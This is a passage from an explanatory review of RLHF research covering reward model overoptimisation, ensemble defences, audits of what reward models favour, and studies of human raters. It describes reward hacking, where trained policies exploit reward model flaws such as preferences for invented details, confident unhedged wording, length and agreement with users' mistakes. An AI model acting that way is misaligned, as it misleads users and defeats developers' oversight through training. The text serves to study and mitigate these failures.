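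The two models are likely to share mistakes because they are similar. In the OpenAI experiment, both were versions of GPT-3. To measure how much a reward model's origin matters, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five models at each of three sizes, differing only in random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times on human comparisons. The 25 reward models at each size had nearly identical accuracy on held-out comparisons. But when one of them chose the best of N answers, the others scored its choices lower than it did, and those from a different pretraining run scored them much lower. Given the same 16 answers, two reward models from different pretraining runs chose different ones as best more than half the time. A judge that shares its pretraining with the reward model will therefore tend to overrate an optimised policy.

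Aouad and colleagues reduced this problem by taking the gold model and the smaller reward models from different families, Llama and Qwen. But both are families of language models and may well share tendencies learned from similar text. The gold model can also make the decline in answer quality look larger than it is. It was trained on ordinary answers, so some of the fall in its scores at high divergence may reflect its own unreliability on strange ones.

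A gold model also lacks the disagreements found among a group of people. Some researchers add random errors to its labels, but these average out over enough comparisons, whereas differences between groups of raters do not. If people are mistaken about what they see, as with the robotic hand that only appeared to grasp an object, the gold model learns the mistake as part of the true reward. Gao and colleagues call this gap between labels and human intent the main limitation of their work.

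Studies with human judgements support the general pattern, but they are less precise. Ziegler, Stiennon and Dubois and their colleagues all saw signs of overoptimisation, though a later paper on ensembles calls this evidence anecdotal. In a more controlled test from 2022, described by Eisenstein and colleagues, Bai and colleagues divided human comparisons into two sets, trained a reward model on each, and optimised a policy against one of the models. Both models' scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the policy moved away from the reference policy. Because both models shared pretraining data, Eisenstein and colleagues think even this gap may understate the problem. The test confirms that a policy exploits the particular reward model used in training, but it does not show when people would begin to find the policy's answers worse. Aouad and colleagues list experiments with human preferences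 as future work.

### Overoptimisation in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet policies trained with it deteriorate in a similar way. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of λ. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset, and its preferences served as the true reward.

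For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. Under weak KL constraints, most models did best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence, the shape of their best-of-N curve, fitted about as well as their reinforcement learning formula, so these data do not show which of the two is right for DPO.

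The smallest model overoptimised almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no overoptimisation under IPO. DPO's logistic loss always falls a little when the gap between the chosen and rejected answers grows. IPO's loss is lowest at a fixed gap, so training does less to keep pushing the policy away from the reference policy.

Rafailov and colleagues argue that performance deteriorates because the loss only weakly constrains the policy. The comparisons cover a tiny fraction of possible answers, and many policies fit them equally well, including some that often give answers no rater has seen. This experiment avoids one weakness of the gold-model design because people supplied the comparisons, but it still relies on GPT-4 to judge which summaries are better.

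### Ensembles and penalties for disagreement

If reward models make different mistakes, using several of them should make each mistake harder to exploit. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this with five reward models trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds. They combined the scores by taking the average, the lowest, or the average minus a multiple of the variance.

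Suppose four models score a poor answer at 0 and the fifth scores it at 5, while all five score a decent answer at 0.8. Averaging favours the poor answer, because its average is 1. Taking the lowest score favours the decent answer, because the poor answer then gets 0 and the decent answer still gets 0.8. Subtracting half the variance from the average also favours the decent answer, because the poor answer then gets 1 − 4/2 = −1.

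Coste and colleagues used a gold model with 7 billion parameters, and in half of the setups they reversed 25% of its labels to imitate disagreement among raters. They tested ensembles of 44-million-parameter models using best-of-N with N = 12,500. When the labels were correct, the ensembles reached a true reward about 30% higher than single reward models did on average. When a quarter of the labels were wrong, the ensembles' true reward was up to about 75% higher. The lowest-score and variance rules showed no overoptimisation, but averaging led to overoptimisation when labels were wrong, as the example would suggest.

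With PPO, these two rules reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty (λ = 0.01) prevented it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model trained on the noisy labels needed λ = 0.2 to prevent overoptimisation and ended with a much lower true reward. Ensembles still helped when the reward models were larger. Adding a fifth member to a four-member ensemble usually made little difference.

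The best-of-N percentages are measured at very strong optimisation, where the true reward from optimising against a single reward model is past its peak. A developer who stopped at the peak would gain less from an ensemble. However, a developer without a gold model does not know where the peak is, so a method that is safe beyond it is useful.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons and reached a less optimistic conclusion. Their ensembles also did better than single reward models, especially when the members came from different pretraining runs, which are expensive. But some faults remained because every member rewarded them. For example, policies trained to be helpful overused one formulaic answer format. The results probably differ because Coste and colleagues' wrong labels were random, so models with different seeds learned different errors from them, whereas people's labels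 contain systematic biases that every member can learn.

Eisenstein and colleagues also had to give the reward models a common zero point, because the lowest of five scores is meaningful only if the models share one. Comparisons alone do not determine the zero point, so the researchers added a small term to the loss that pulls the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero.

In June 2026, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derived all three of Coste and colleagues' rules from one formula. They imagine an adversary who can give more weight to the ensemble members with low scores but pays λ for each unit of KL divergence from equal weights. If the members' scores are r₁ to r_k, the worst the adversary can do is to reduce the effective reward to

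−λ · log( ( e^(−r₁/λ) + … + e^(−r_k/λ) ) / k ).

When λ is very large, the penalty keeps the weights from changing, and the result is the average. As λ approaches zero, the adversary can put all the weight on the lowest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the result is the average minus the variance divided by 2λ, which is the variance rule with its multiplier set by λ.

For the poor answer in the example, the formula gives 0.82 at λ = 10, close to the variance rule's 0.80. At λ = 1 it gives 0.22, while the variance rule gives −1, lower than any member's score. The variance rule lowers the score too much here because four zeros and a five are far from a normal distribution. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule for small ensembles, because five scores are too few to estimate the shape of a distribution. Even when scores are normally distributed, a variance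 estimated from five of them has a typical error of about 71%.

The paper uses the same λ for the adversary and the policy's KL penalty, which it acknowledges is a simplification. It also shows that a Bayesian derivation leads to the same formula with the signs reversed, so that disagreement raises the effective reward. Caution about uncertain answers is therefore an extra assumption that the developer makes to prevent reward hacking. The paper contains no experiments. Like every ensemble method, its formula cannot correct an answer that all members overrate equally, because their disagreement is zero and the effective reward is the inflated score.

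Running several reward models on every answer also takes a lot of computation. One alternative is a single model that estimates its own uncertainty, as in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025). Another is WARM, proposed by Ramé and colleagues in 2024, which averages the parameters of several reward models fine-tuned from the same initial model, so that only one model has to run. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) uses WARM as a baseline and averages six reward models. However, Eisenstein and colleagues found that errors overlap most among reward models with a common origin. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), WARM did not stop training from amplifying a bias that the reward models shared.

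### Fresh comparisons during training

Gao and colleagues also used their curve to estimate the benefit of refitting the reward model to fresh comparisons during training. They assumed that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances d add up. If the policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, the gain in true reward is

d·( a − b·log d + b·log k ).

The extra term appears because each round starts again on the steep early part of the curve. In the earlier reinforcement learning example, the gain at d ≈ 4.5 was 0.9. Dividing the same distance into two rounds would raise it to about 1.5. The formula cannot hold for every k, because the predicted gain would grow without limit as the rounds became shorter.

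Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated rounds of RLHF on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for simulating human feedback. Overoptimisation tended to decrease from round to round as the reward models came closer to the true preferences. This suggests that a and b improve over the rounds rather than staying constant, which would make Gao and colleagues' estimate too cautious. The results also depended on which policy each round started from. With some choices, training often failed to recover from overoptimisation in an early round.

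Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic about repeated training. In their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, they argue that a policy and its evaluator often come to share blind spots as they adapt to each other. An experiment with a gold model is poorly suited to testing this, because every new label is correct by definition and can expose a reward model's error. Raters who overlook the same fault in each round would not correct the error, however often the developer asked them.

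## Audits of what trained reward models favour

Developers who train a reward model on human preferences have no gold model to check its scores against, but they can still find out which features of an answer raise the score. Such an audit needs only the finished reward model, so it can reveal faults before anyone trains a policy.

### Length

The simplest audit measures a surface feature and correlates it with the score. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), for example, measures length in characters and paragraphing by the number of line breaks.

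In *A Long Way to Go*, the classic study of length, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three datasets. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and score averaged 0.72 for the dataset of human judgements of long answers to open questions, 0.55 for answers to technical questions ranked by upvotes, and 0.67 for conversations in which a language model had written one answer to be good and the other to be bad.

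Unlike most auditors, they also trained policies. PPO lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens on the open questions, from 203 to 257 on the technical ones and from 59 to 94 in the conversations. To measure how much of the reward gain came from length, they sorted the answers into bands of 20 tokens and compared scores within each band. Within bands, only 2% of the gain remained on the open questions, 27% in the conversations and 53% on the technical questions.

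They then replaced the reward model with the formula 1 − |length/L − 1|, which is highest when an answer has a chosen length L. On the three datasets, policies trained on this formula beat the supervised model in 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons, against 58%, 58% and 63% for policies trained on the learned rewards. Language models judged these comparisons and may favour long answers. Such a bias would not fully explain the results, because picking the longest of eight answers from the supervised model won less often on all three datasets, even though it gave longer answers than the formula did on two of them.

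The comparisons themselves favoured length only slightly. The longer answer won 56% of the time on the open questions, 60% on the technical ones and 63% in the conversations. A small imbalance can still produce a high correlation, because correlation measures how consistently the score rises with length, not by how much. A reward model that had learned only to favour length would show a near-perfect correlation even if longer answers won just 51% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues found something close to this, with reward models that remained unsure about most training pairs and, where they were confident, mostly preferred the longer answer, even when it was the wrong choice.

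### Editing one attribute

Longer answers often contain more information, so a correlation between length and score does not show that length itself raises the score. A better test is to change one attribute of an answer and score both versions. The size of the bias is the average of r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₀), where y₁ has the attribute and y₀ is the same answer without it.

A language model usually does the editing, and it may change other things by accident. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tries to prevent one such change by telling the model to keep the length roughly the same when it makes a vague answer concrete. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, use editing models from three companies, because an effect that appears with all three is less likely to come from the way one model edits.

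One audit tested how formatting affects the scores given by Skywork-V2-8B, an open reward model that was built on Meta's Llama 3.1 and led a public leaderboard at the time. Over a broad mix of prompts, bold text raised the score by 0.39 on average, lists made almost no difference, and emoji lowered it by 2.20. On requests for how-to guides, however, lists raised it by 2.30. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response that scores 0.39 higher than another has a 60% chance of being preferred, and one that scores 2.30 higher has a 91% chance. Averaging over all prompts would have hidden the preference for lists in how-to guides. Lists suit such guides, though, so calling this preference a bias requires some standard of quality.

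Questions with known answers provide such a standard. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, gave five reward models a wrong answer to a school mathematics problem, a correct answer of about the same length, and a padded version of the correct answer, nearly three times as long. Padding should not affect how often the correct answer beats the wrong one. An older reward model, from 2023, usually preferred the correct answer when it was padded, but only about half the time when it was not. Several newer models instead preferred the wrong answer more often when the correct one was padded. Their developers had overcorrected when they curated the training data to remove the preference for length.

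Skywork-V2-8B, one of these newer models, penalised padding, but its scores still rose with length over a varied set of answers, with a correlation of 0.27. These results are compatible if the longer answers in the varied set tend to be better, since padding makes an answer longer without improving it.

Fein and colleagues also found a bias against admitting doubt. Starting a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" reduced the reward models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. All five preferred a wrong answer stated flatly to the same answer with a hedge, so training a language model to maximise their scores would favour confident wording whether or not the answer is right. Their choices also depended on the correct option's position in a list, and all five sometimes rewarded agreement with a user's mistake. Scores correlated weakly, at about 0.1 on average, with how typical an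 answer was of a particular language model's writing, but each reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models.

### Scoring every token

Editing can test only attributes that somebody has thought of. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, avoided this limitation by scoring every token in the vocabulary as a reply to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" There are about 128,000 such replies for reward models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma. The resulting ranking is complete and does not depend on which answers a policy happens to produce. Llama 3 has about 16 billion possible two-token replies, so the researchers had to use an approximate search for longer replies.

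Christian and colleagues examined ten open reward models that performed well on a public benchmark. Two of these came from the same developer but ranked replies very differently. The one built on Gemma gave its highest score to "LOVE", and the one built on Llama to "freedom". The Gemma model gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence, and the Llama model mostly to fragments of computer code. Both also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals". The researchers think this happens because such words appear disproportionately in unsafe or rejected training answers, although they did not test this explanation.

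More common words also tended to score higher. Even after the researchers controlled for how positive each word is, this held for eight of the ten reward models on the question about the worst thing ever, but for only two on the question about the best thing ever.

The researchers compared the rewards with human opinion using data from a website where more than 12,000 visitors had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts. The rank correlation between a reward model and the visitors averaged 0.29, compared with 0.55 between two reward models. Five of the ten reward models gave "Unconditional love" the highest score, and one gave it to "Sports bra". The visitors were not a representative sample. They also saw pictures as well as names, so part of the gap between them and the reward models may come from the different task. The reward models all scored the same text,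 so a difference in task cannot explain their disagreement with each other.

### Values inherited from pretraining

The contrast between "love" and "freedom" led to a larger study, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026). A reward model usually starts as a language model, called its base model, and the researchers asked to what extent the base model's values persist after training on preferences.

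They tested ten leading open reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma, with 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They scored words from a dictionary psychologists had compiled for two broad kinds of value, agency and communion. Agency covers individual goals, such as "freedom" and "success", and communion covers relationships, such as "love" and "family".

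When the prompt asked for the best thing, the Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma ones did, and the Gemma reward models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing, as expected if the models differ in values and not just in which words are familiar. The averages differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. If two normal distributions are that far apart, a random draw from the higher one beats a random draw from the lower one about 61% of the time.

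The difference is relative, because communion words outnumbered agency words among the ten highest-scoring tokens in both families. On average, those ten tokens included five communion words and no agency words for a Gemma reward model, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for a Llama one. The families also differed on a second dictionary, of moral terms. On the positive questions, Llama reward models ranked words for authority and fairness higher, while Gemma ones favoured care, loyalty and sanctity. On the negative questions, only the result for care clearly reversed, so the evidence from this dictionary is weaker.

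Christian and colleagues traced the difference to the base models. The probabilities that Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B assigned to agency and communion words showed the same pattern in both the instruction-tuned and pretrained-only versions.

They also compared the models through the reward that DPO reads off two policies, λ·log(π₂/π₁), with one model as π₁ and the other as π₂. In practice, the largest ratios belong to tokens that neither model would ever write. The researchers therefore weighted each log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

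½(π₁ + π₂) · log( π₂/π₁ ).

A token whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million has a log-ratio of 6.9 but a weighted score of only 0.0000035. A token that rises from 10% to 50% has a log-ratio of 1.6 and a weighted score of 0.48. To check the measure, the team trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, and it recovered all ten.

Among the 85,517 tokens shared by Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" scored highest in the comparison from Gemma to Llama, and "Love" scored lower than every token except a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of larger and smaller models from the two families, and the gap generally grew with model size.

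Finally, the researchers trained their own reward models on the two small base models, with identical comparisons and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between Llama and Gemma was widest at the start and narrowed only for about the first third of training. They repeated the experiment with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another dataset. The source of the data made little difference, but the amount mattered, and about 100,000 comparisons were needed to mitigate the gap.

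A third base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B, leaned towards communion more strongly than Gemma, and its gap to the other two remained even after 100,000 comparisons. A large gap between Llama and Gemma also remained in reward models that another group had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. That group used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may have preserved its values too.

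Preference datasets probably contain few comparisons that bear on whether love is greater than freedom, in which case training would do little to change the base model's leaning. Neither answer is wrong, but a developer would be mistaken to believe that the reward reflects the raters' values here. If the policy and the reward model share a base model, the leaning also enters the formula for the optimal policy twice, through π_ref and r. However, the evidence comes from very short answers, and the team trained only a small set of added parameters in each reward model, so training all the parameters might remove more of the leaning.

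### Automated searches for biases

Token search needs no list of suspected biases but works only for short replies. Wang and colleagues automate the search for biases in full-length answers. They show a language model several answers to a prompt with their scores, and ask what the high-scoring ones have in common. They test each suggested feature by editing answers, and keep the features that the reward model scores highest and a judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, rates lowest. A language model then proposes variations on these features, and the cycle repeats.

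Their strangest finding was that Skywork-V2-8B rewards extra space between words. A typing error in one sampled answer had prompted the suggestion that the model might reward misspellings. It did not, and repeated words scored even lower. Extra space between words, tested next, raised the score by 0.91. Triple spaces, tested after that, raised it by 0.41, although the judge preferred them only 3% of the time.

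Another bias, which seems more harmful, appeared on questions about plausible but invented events, where made-up quotations from officials raised the score. The researchers then tested false but believable details more broadly and found that they raised the score by 2.52, equivalent to a 93% chance of winning. The judge preferred these answers only 16% of the time. In total, the search produced 17 candidate biases across 7 of 20 topics, and 10 of them held up for both the reward model and the judge on new prompts.

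To estimate what such a search misses, the team planted artificial biases, such as a bonus for section headings. The first step usually found a bias if some of the sampled answers had the relevant attribute and some did not, but it often failed when the attribute was very rare or almost universal. Repeated variation can reach rarer attributes, as it did with the triple spaces. It also seemed to work better than testing one large batch of suggestions, though the team ran each version only once.

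Like a gold model, a judge cannot expose a bias that it shares with the reward model. *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses human choices instead. It keeps a suspected bias only if the reward model's preference contradicts a person's and adding and removing the feature both change the score as expected. It samples only 50 pairs for each reward model, so it too can miss rare faults. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use the reward model itself to search for answers it misjudges, then use those answers to improve it. *BiasScope* (2026) automates the search for biases in language models that act as judges. It has them explain their wrong verdicts at length and looks for biases in the explanations.

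### Removing a known bias

Singhal and colleagues tried to remove length bias by balancing the data so that longer answers were preferred as often as shorter ones. The correlation between reward and length fell to about −0.1 on the open and technical questions, but only from 0.67 to 0.62 in the conversations. Accuracy on held-out comparisons fell in all three, to 53% on the open questions, barely better than guessing. Some of this loss is expected because the held-out comparisons also favour longer answers. On the technical questions, accuracy fell from 70% to 62%, yet the policy trained on the balanced reward beat the ordinary PPO policy 57% of the time, with answers little more than half as long.

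More recent methods alter the finished reward model. Fein and colleagues take h, the list of numbers from which the last layer computes the score, and average it over answers with an attribute and over answers without it. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, is a direction p. They then remove that direction from every answer:

h_new = h − (p·h)p.

If the last layer is linear, with score w·h, this is the same as replacing w with w − (w·p)p. *BiasReducer* (2026) edits w directly and chooses which attributes to correct for each new dataset.

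The method works well when p contains only the unwanted attribute. Suppose h has two entries, correctness and length, with weights of 2 and 1. If p is (0, 1), the new weights are 2 and 0, and the length bias is gone. If the examples mix the two attributes and p is (0.6, 0.8), the new weights are 0.8 and −0.6, so the reward model gives correctness less weight and penalises length.

In Fein and colleagues' tests, the correction reduced the older model's correlation between length and score from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy across the five reward models on a general benchmark fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the corrected reward models chose the best of 64 answers to mathematics problems, accuracy rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. A similar correction for stated confidence doubled one reward model's ability to match confidence to correctness, but at full strength it made another's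 much worse. When the researchers corrected for agreement with the user, every setting that reduced agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with correct ones or caused some other harm. They conclude that this method can remove simple biases, such as length, but that agreement and writing style are too entangled with useful information.

### Raters, data and base models

These corrections don't address the cause of the bias, and a lasting fix depends on what that cause is. To find out whether raters are responsible, a developer can show them pairs of responses that differ only in the suspected attribute. If raters prefer the responses with that attribute, the developer can change their instructions or training, or correct for the preference.

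The choice of data can create a bias even if every label is right. *UNMASK* (2026) searched a benchmark of preferred and rejected answers for surface features that predict the preferred one, without using any reward model. Among the safety questions, the odds that an answer was preferred were up to 161 times higher if it contained an apologetic refusal. Refusing may well be correct on all those questions, but a reward model trained on similar data could learn to reward the apology on harmless requests too. The low scores for minority groups may have a similar cause. The remedy for this kind of bias is to add comparisons where the feature appears in the rejected answer, such as harmless requests where the refusal is rejected. Length bias also comes partly from the choice of data, since Singhal and colleagues found the largest length imbalance in the conversations, where no human had chosen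 between the answers.

When reward models with different base models are trained on the same comparisons and still disagree, this reveals a bias from the base model. Giving raters new instructions would not help unless the comparisons they then made covered the values affected by the bias. To reduce the bias, the developer can collect many more comparisons, choose another base model or, if it controls pretraining, change the pretraining data.

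### From a biased reward to a biased policy

An audit cannot show that a policy will learn to exploit a bias, because that also depends, as with sycophancy, on how often the reference policy already shows the behaviour. Suppose that bold text and triple spaces each raise the score by 0.4, and that λ is 0.1. Optimisation then multiplies the odds of each by e⁴, or about 55. This would raise the share of answers with bold text from half to 98%, but the share with triple spaces only from one in a million to about one in 18,000. Wang and colleagues therefore warn that a policy may never learn some of the biases they found.

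Most of the recent audits did not train a policy. Fein and colleagues used best-of-N but did not study what policies learn. Christian and colleagues expect the difference between agency and communion to affect deployed models, because it appears among the highest-scoring tokens, but they did not train a policy either. The policies from 2023 provide direct evidence that training exploits the length bias. Getting such evidence for invented details, hedging and inherited values still requires training policies on the audited rewards and measuring how their answers change.

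## Studies of the people who give the feedback

Auditing a reward model shows which features raise its score, but not whether raters wanted those features. Researchers can find that out only by studying the comparisons and the people who made them.

### How often raters agree

Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. Agreement was slightly higher, at 77.3%, among contractors who had supplied no training data and taken no screening test. In OpenAI's earlier summarisation project, even the researchers, who knew the task well, agreed with one another only 73% of the time.

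*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports the lowest of the commonly quoted agreement rates, about 63%. This is how often Anthropic's researchers agreed with crowdworkers, not how often crowdworkers agreed with each other. The figure is based on about 320 comparisons, which the researchers suspected were a poor sample because their reward model also did worse on them than on the full test set.

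Disagreement between raters limits how accurate a reward model can appear. Developers usually measure accuracy as the share of held-out comparisons in which the model gives the rater's choice the higher score. Suppose a share p of raters would pick the more popular answer in a pair. The best possible model always predicts the popular answer and is right with probability p, while two random raters agree with probability p² + (1−p)². If p is the same for every pair, 72.6% agreement means that p is about 0.84, so no model can be more than 84% accurate. If raters are instead unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, agreement is still 72.6%, but no model can be more than 72.6% accurate. Any other mixture of easy and contested pairs gives a maximum accuracy between these two.

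InstructGPT's reward models predicted their raters' choices with 72.4% accuracy, which may therefore be close to the highest accuracy possible or more than 11 percentage points below it. For raters who agree 63% of the time, the highest possible accuracy is between 63% and 76%.

Several labels per pair would help distinguish these cases. If p is 0.84 everywhere, a majority of three raters picks the popular answer 93% of the time, so a model tested against majority labels could be 93% accurate. If half the pairs split raters evenly, the majority label on those pairs is still random, and the maximum accuracy barely rises however many raters the developer hires.

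Developers can also raise the ceiling on a reward model's measured accuracy by discarding difficult pairs. Anthropic kept only comparisons in which the crowdworker reported a preference stronger than the weakest option. The public version of HelpSteer2, a preference dataset from Nvidia, leaves out samples with high disagreement. Discarding pairs makes a reward model look more accurate without improving it on questions that divide people. Disagreement is also common with images and video, which are harder to judge. *Omni-Reward* (2025) dropped 15% of its samples because its annotators, a small group of PhD students, could not agree, and *SoliReward* (2025) cites a set of video ratings with agreement barely above chance.

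### Error, ambiguity and taste

The right way for a developer to handle disagreement between raters depends on its cause. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotators, traces disagreement to the data, the task or the annotators, and separates random from systematic variation. A model can learn systematic differences, such as one group of raters preferring short answers, if its training data identifies who gave each label.

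*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines individual raters' labels from two datasets whose earlier releases included only combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. The paper counts a pair as divergent if raters preferred different answers and at least one preference was more than slight. This was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

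The researchers then read a sample of divergent pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair could have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
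| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Factual or other errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

The remaining categories concern refusals. For example, raters disagreed about whether a model should explain acceptable ways to discipline a pet physically or reject the idea. An ambiguous prompt asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer described itself as a robust, scalable server, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. A rater could prefer either answer without making a mistake.

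The researchers conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than annotator errors. The exact percentages are less certain. The team drew up the categories from 100 pairs per dataset, and when three of the researchers independently labelled 50 more from each, they agreed only moderately on the causes (a Cohen's kappa of just under 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Raters with the same taste can also disagree because one notices an error in an answer and another doesn't.

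Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets, which complicates the evidence on length bias. Raters as a group may slightly prefer longer answers even though many individuals want shorter ones. A reward model that learns to favor longer answers would then match the average preference but be wrong about a large minority of raters.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues also tested whether reward models give two answers similar scores when raters disagree about which is better, as they ideally would. The gap between Bradley–Terry models' scores was about as large as when raters agreed, even when the researchers trained the models on every individual label. Training on the majority's choice also led models to predict a clear preference between tied answers. Where most raters in MultiPref saw no difference, a model trained this way still gave the higher-scoring answer a 66% chance of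 being preferred on average, compared with 58% for a model trained on all labels.

Their remedy, like that of Siththaranjan and colleagues, is a reward model that predicts a distribution of scores for each answer. It distinguished divided pairs from agreed ones better than standard models did, with a gain of 0.16 in AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen divided pair looks more divided to the model than a randomly chosen agreed one. (Random guessing gives 0.5.)

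### Who the raters are

The early systems relied on a small and unusual group of raters. Anthropic began with US-based workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, about 20 of whom initially produced roughly 80% of the data. The researchers chose whom to keep by how varied and sophisticated their conversations were, not by their agreement or accuracy, because they guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well.

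Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, reviewed 281 papers on making language models behave in socially desirable ways. They found that the papers often failed to define the population whose judgements should count. Without that definition, nobody can tell whether a sample of raters is biased.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited a much broader group of 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, at the end of 2023. They drew census-matched samples from the UK and the US, and ran 33 separate national studies with quotas that balanced the other regions of the world. Participants first completed a survey about themselves and what they wanted from a language model. They then held about six conversations, divided among topics of any kind, topics related to their values, and topics controversial where they lived.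 Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and participants rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers instructed the models to use at most 50 words so that length would not sway the ratings.

Participants largely agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness matter, with average importance ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100. They were much more divided on whether a model should reflect their own values, with an average rating of 54 and answers spread across the whole scale. Model rankings also depended on who was asked. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than overall, and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa.

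Some of these shifts may be due to chance, since random samples of 100 participants also produced unstable rankings. People in different regions may also have discussed different subjects. But differences between individuals persisted when the prompt was the same. In one cluster of nearly identical prompts, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists.

Kirk and colleagues used the data to simulate what happens when a small panel of people chooses a model for everyone. Smaller panels were more likely to choose a model that the wider population rated poorly. All-male panels tended to choose models that were worse for everyone else. In the US sample, panels of 100 white participants chose slightly better for the population as a whole than representative panels of the same size, but worse for non-white participants. A choice that is better on average can therefore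 be worse for a minority, as the proofs about average utility also imply.

No model suited everyone. If a US participant saw the most popular model alongside three others picked at random, the chance that they rated it highest was 45%, compared with 25% for a random choice.

### Choices that raters never get to make

Even a diverse group of raters can express preferences only among the answers it sees. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If the model writes only secular replies, the raters' comparisons won't reveal this difference, however many of the raters are religious.

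Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured how serious this problem is. The polling company YouGov surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts, translated into the local language, and chose between four answers. The researchers had generated three of these with language models and curated them by hand to differ in values. On most prompts the answers varied along one of two scales from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One scale runs from traditional to secular values. The other runs from survival values, which emphasize physical and economic security, to self-expression values, which emphasize individual autonomy.

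People's preferences varied widely within every country, but the answers of 21 language models did not. In English, nearly all the answers were secular and favoured self-expression, a combination that matched only 41% of people's preferences. Only 15% of sets of four answers sampled from the same model contained a traditional answer. If the chance of a traditional answer is the same for every prompt, about 4% of single answers are traditional, and a developer would have to sample 23 answers per prompt to get at least one traditional answer 60% of the time.

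To fix this, the researchers ask the model for four answers at once and tell it to make them represent diverse values. This raised the share of four-answer sets containing a traditional answer from 15% to 60%, and the share containing a survival-oriented answer from 30% to 53%. To test the effect on training, they took PRISM's prompts and had GPT-4o pick the answers that best fitted a given value. Models fine-tuned on ordinary samples hardly moved towards that value, even when the samples came from 21 different models. Models fine-tuned on the diverse sets beat the original model about 70–90% of the time. The experiment shows that the available answers limit what a model can learn, but GPT-4o both labelled the training data and judged the results, so people might not notice the improvement.

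The team then used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, and the median participant made 67 comparisons, versus 19 in PRISM. With this many labels, researchers can begin to separate an individual's inconsistency from real differences between people.

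Diverse candidate answers have a drawback, however. Oko and colleagues proved that the average satisfaction RLHF delivers is best protected when the compared answers come from the reference policy, which rarely gives the kind of answers that are written to be diverse. But comparing only the policy's usual answers reveals nothing about preferences for other answers. As a compromise, Community Alignment includes one ordinary answer with three diverse ones at the start of each conversation.

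### Age and other group differences

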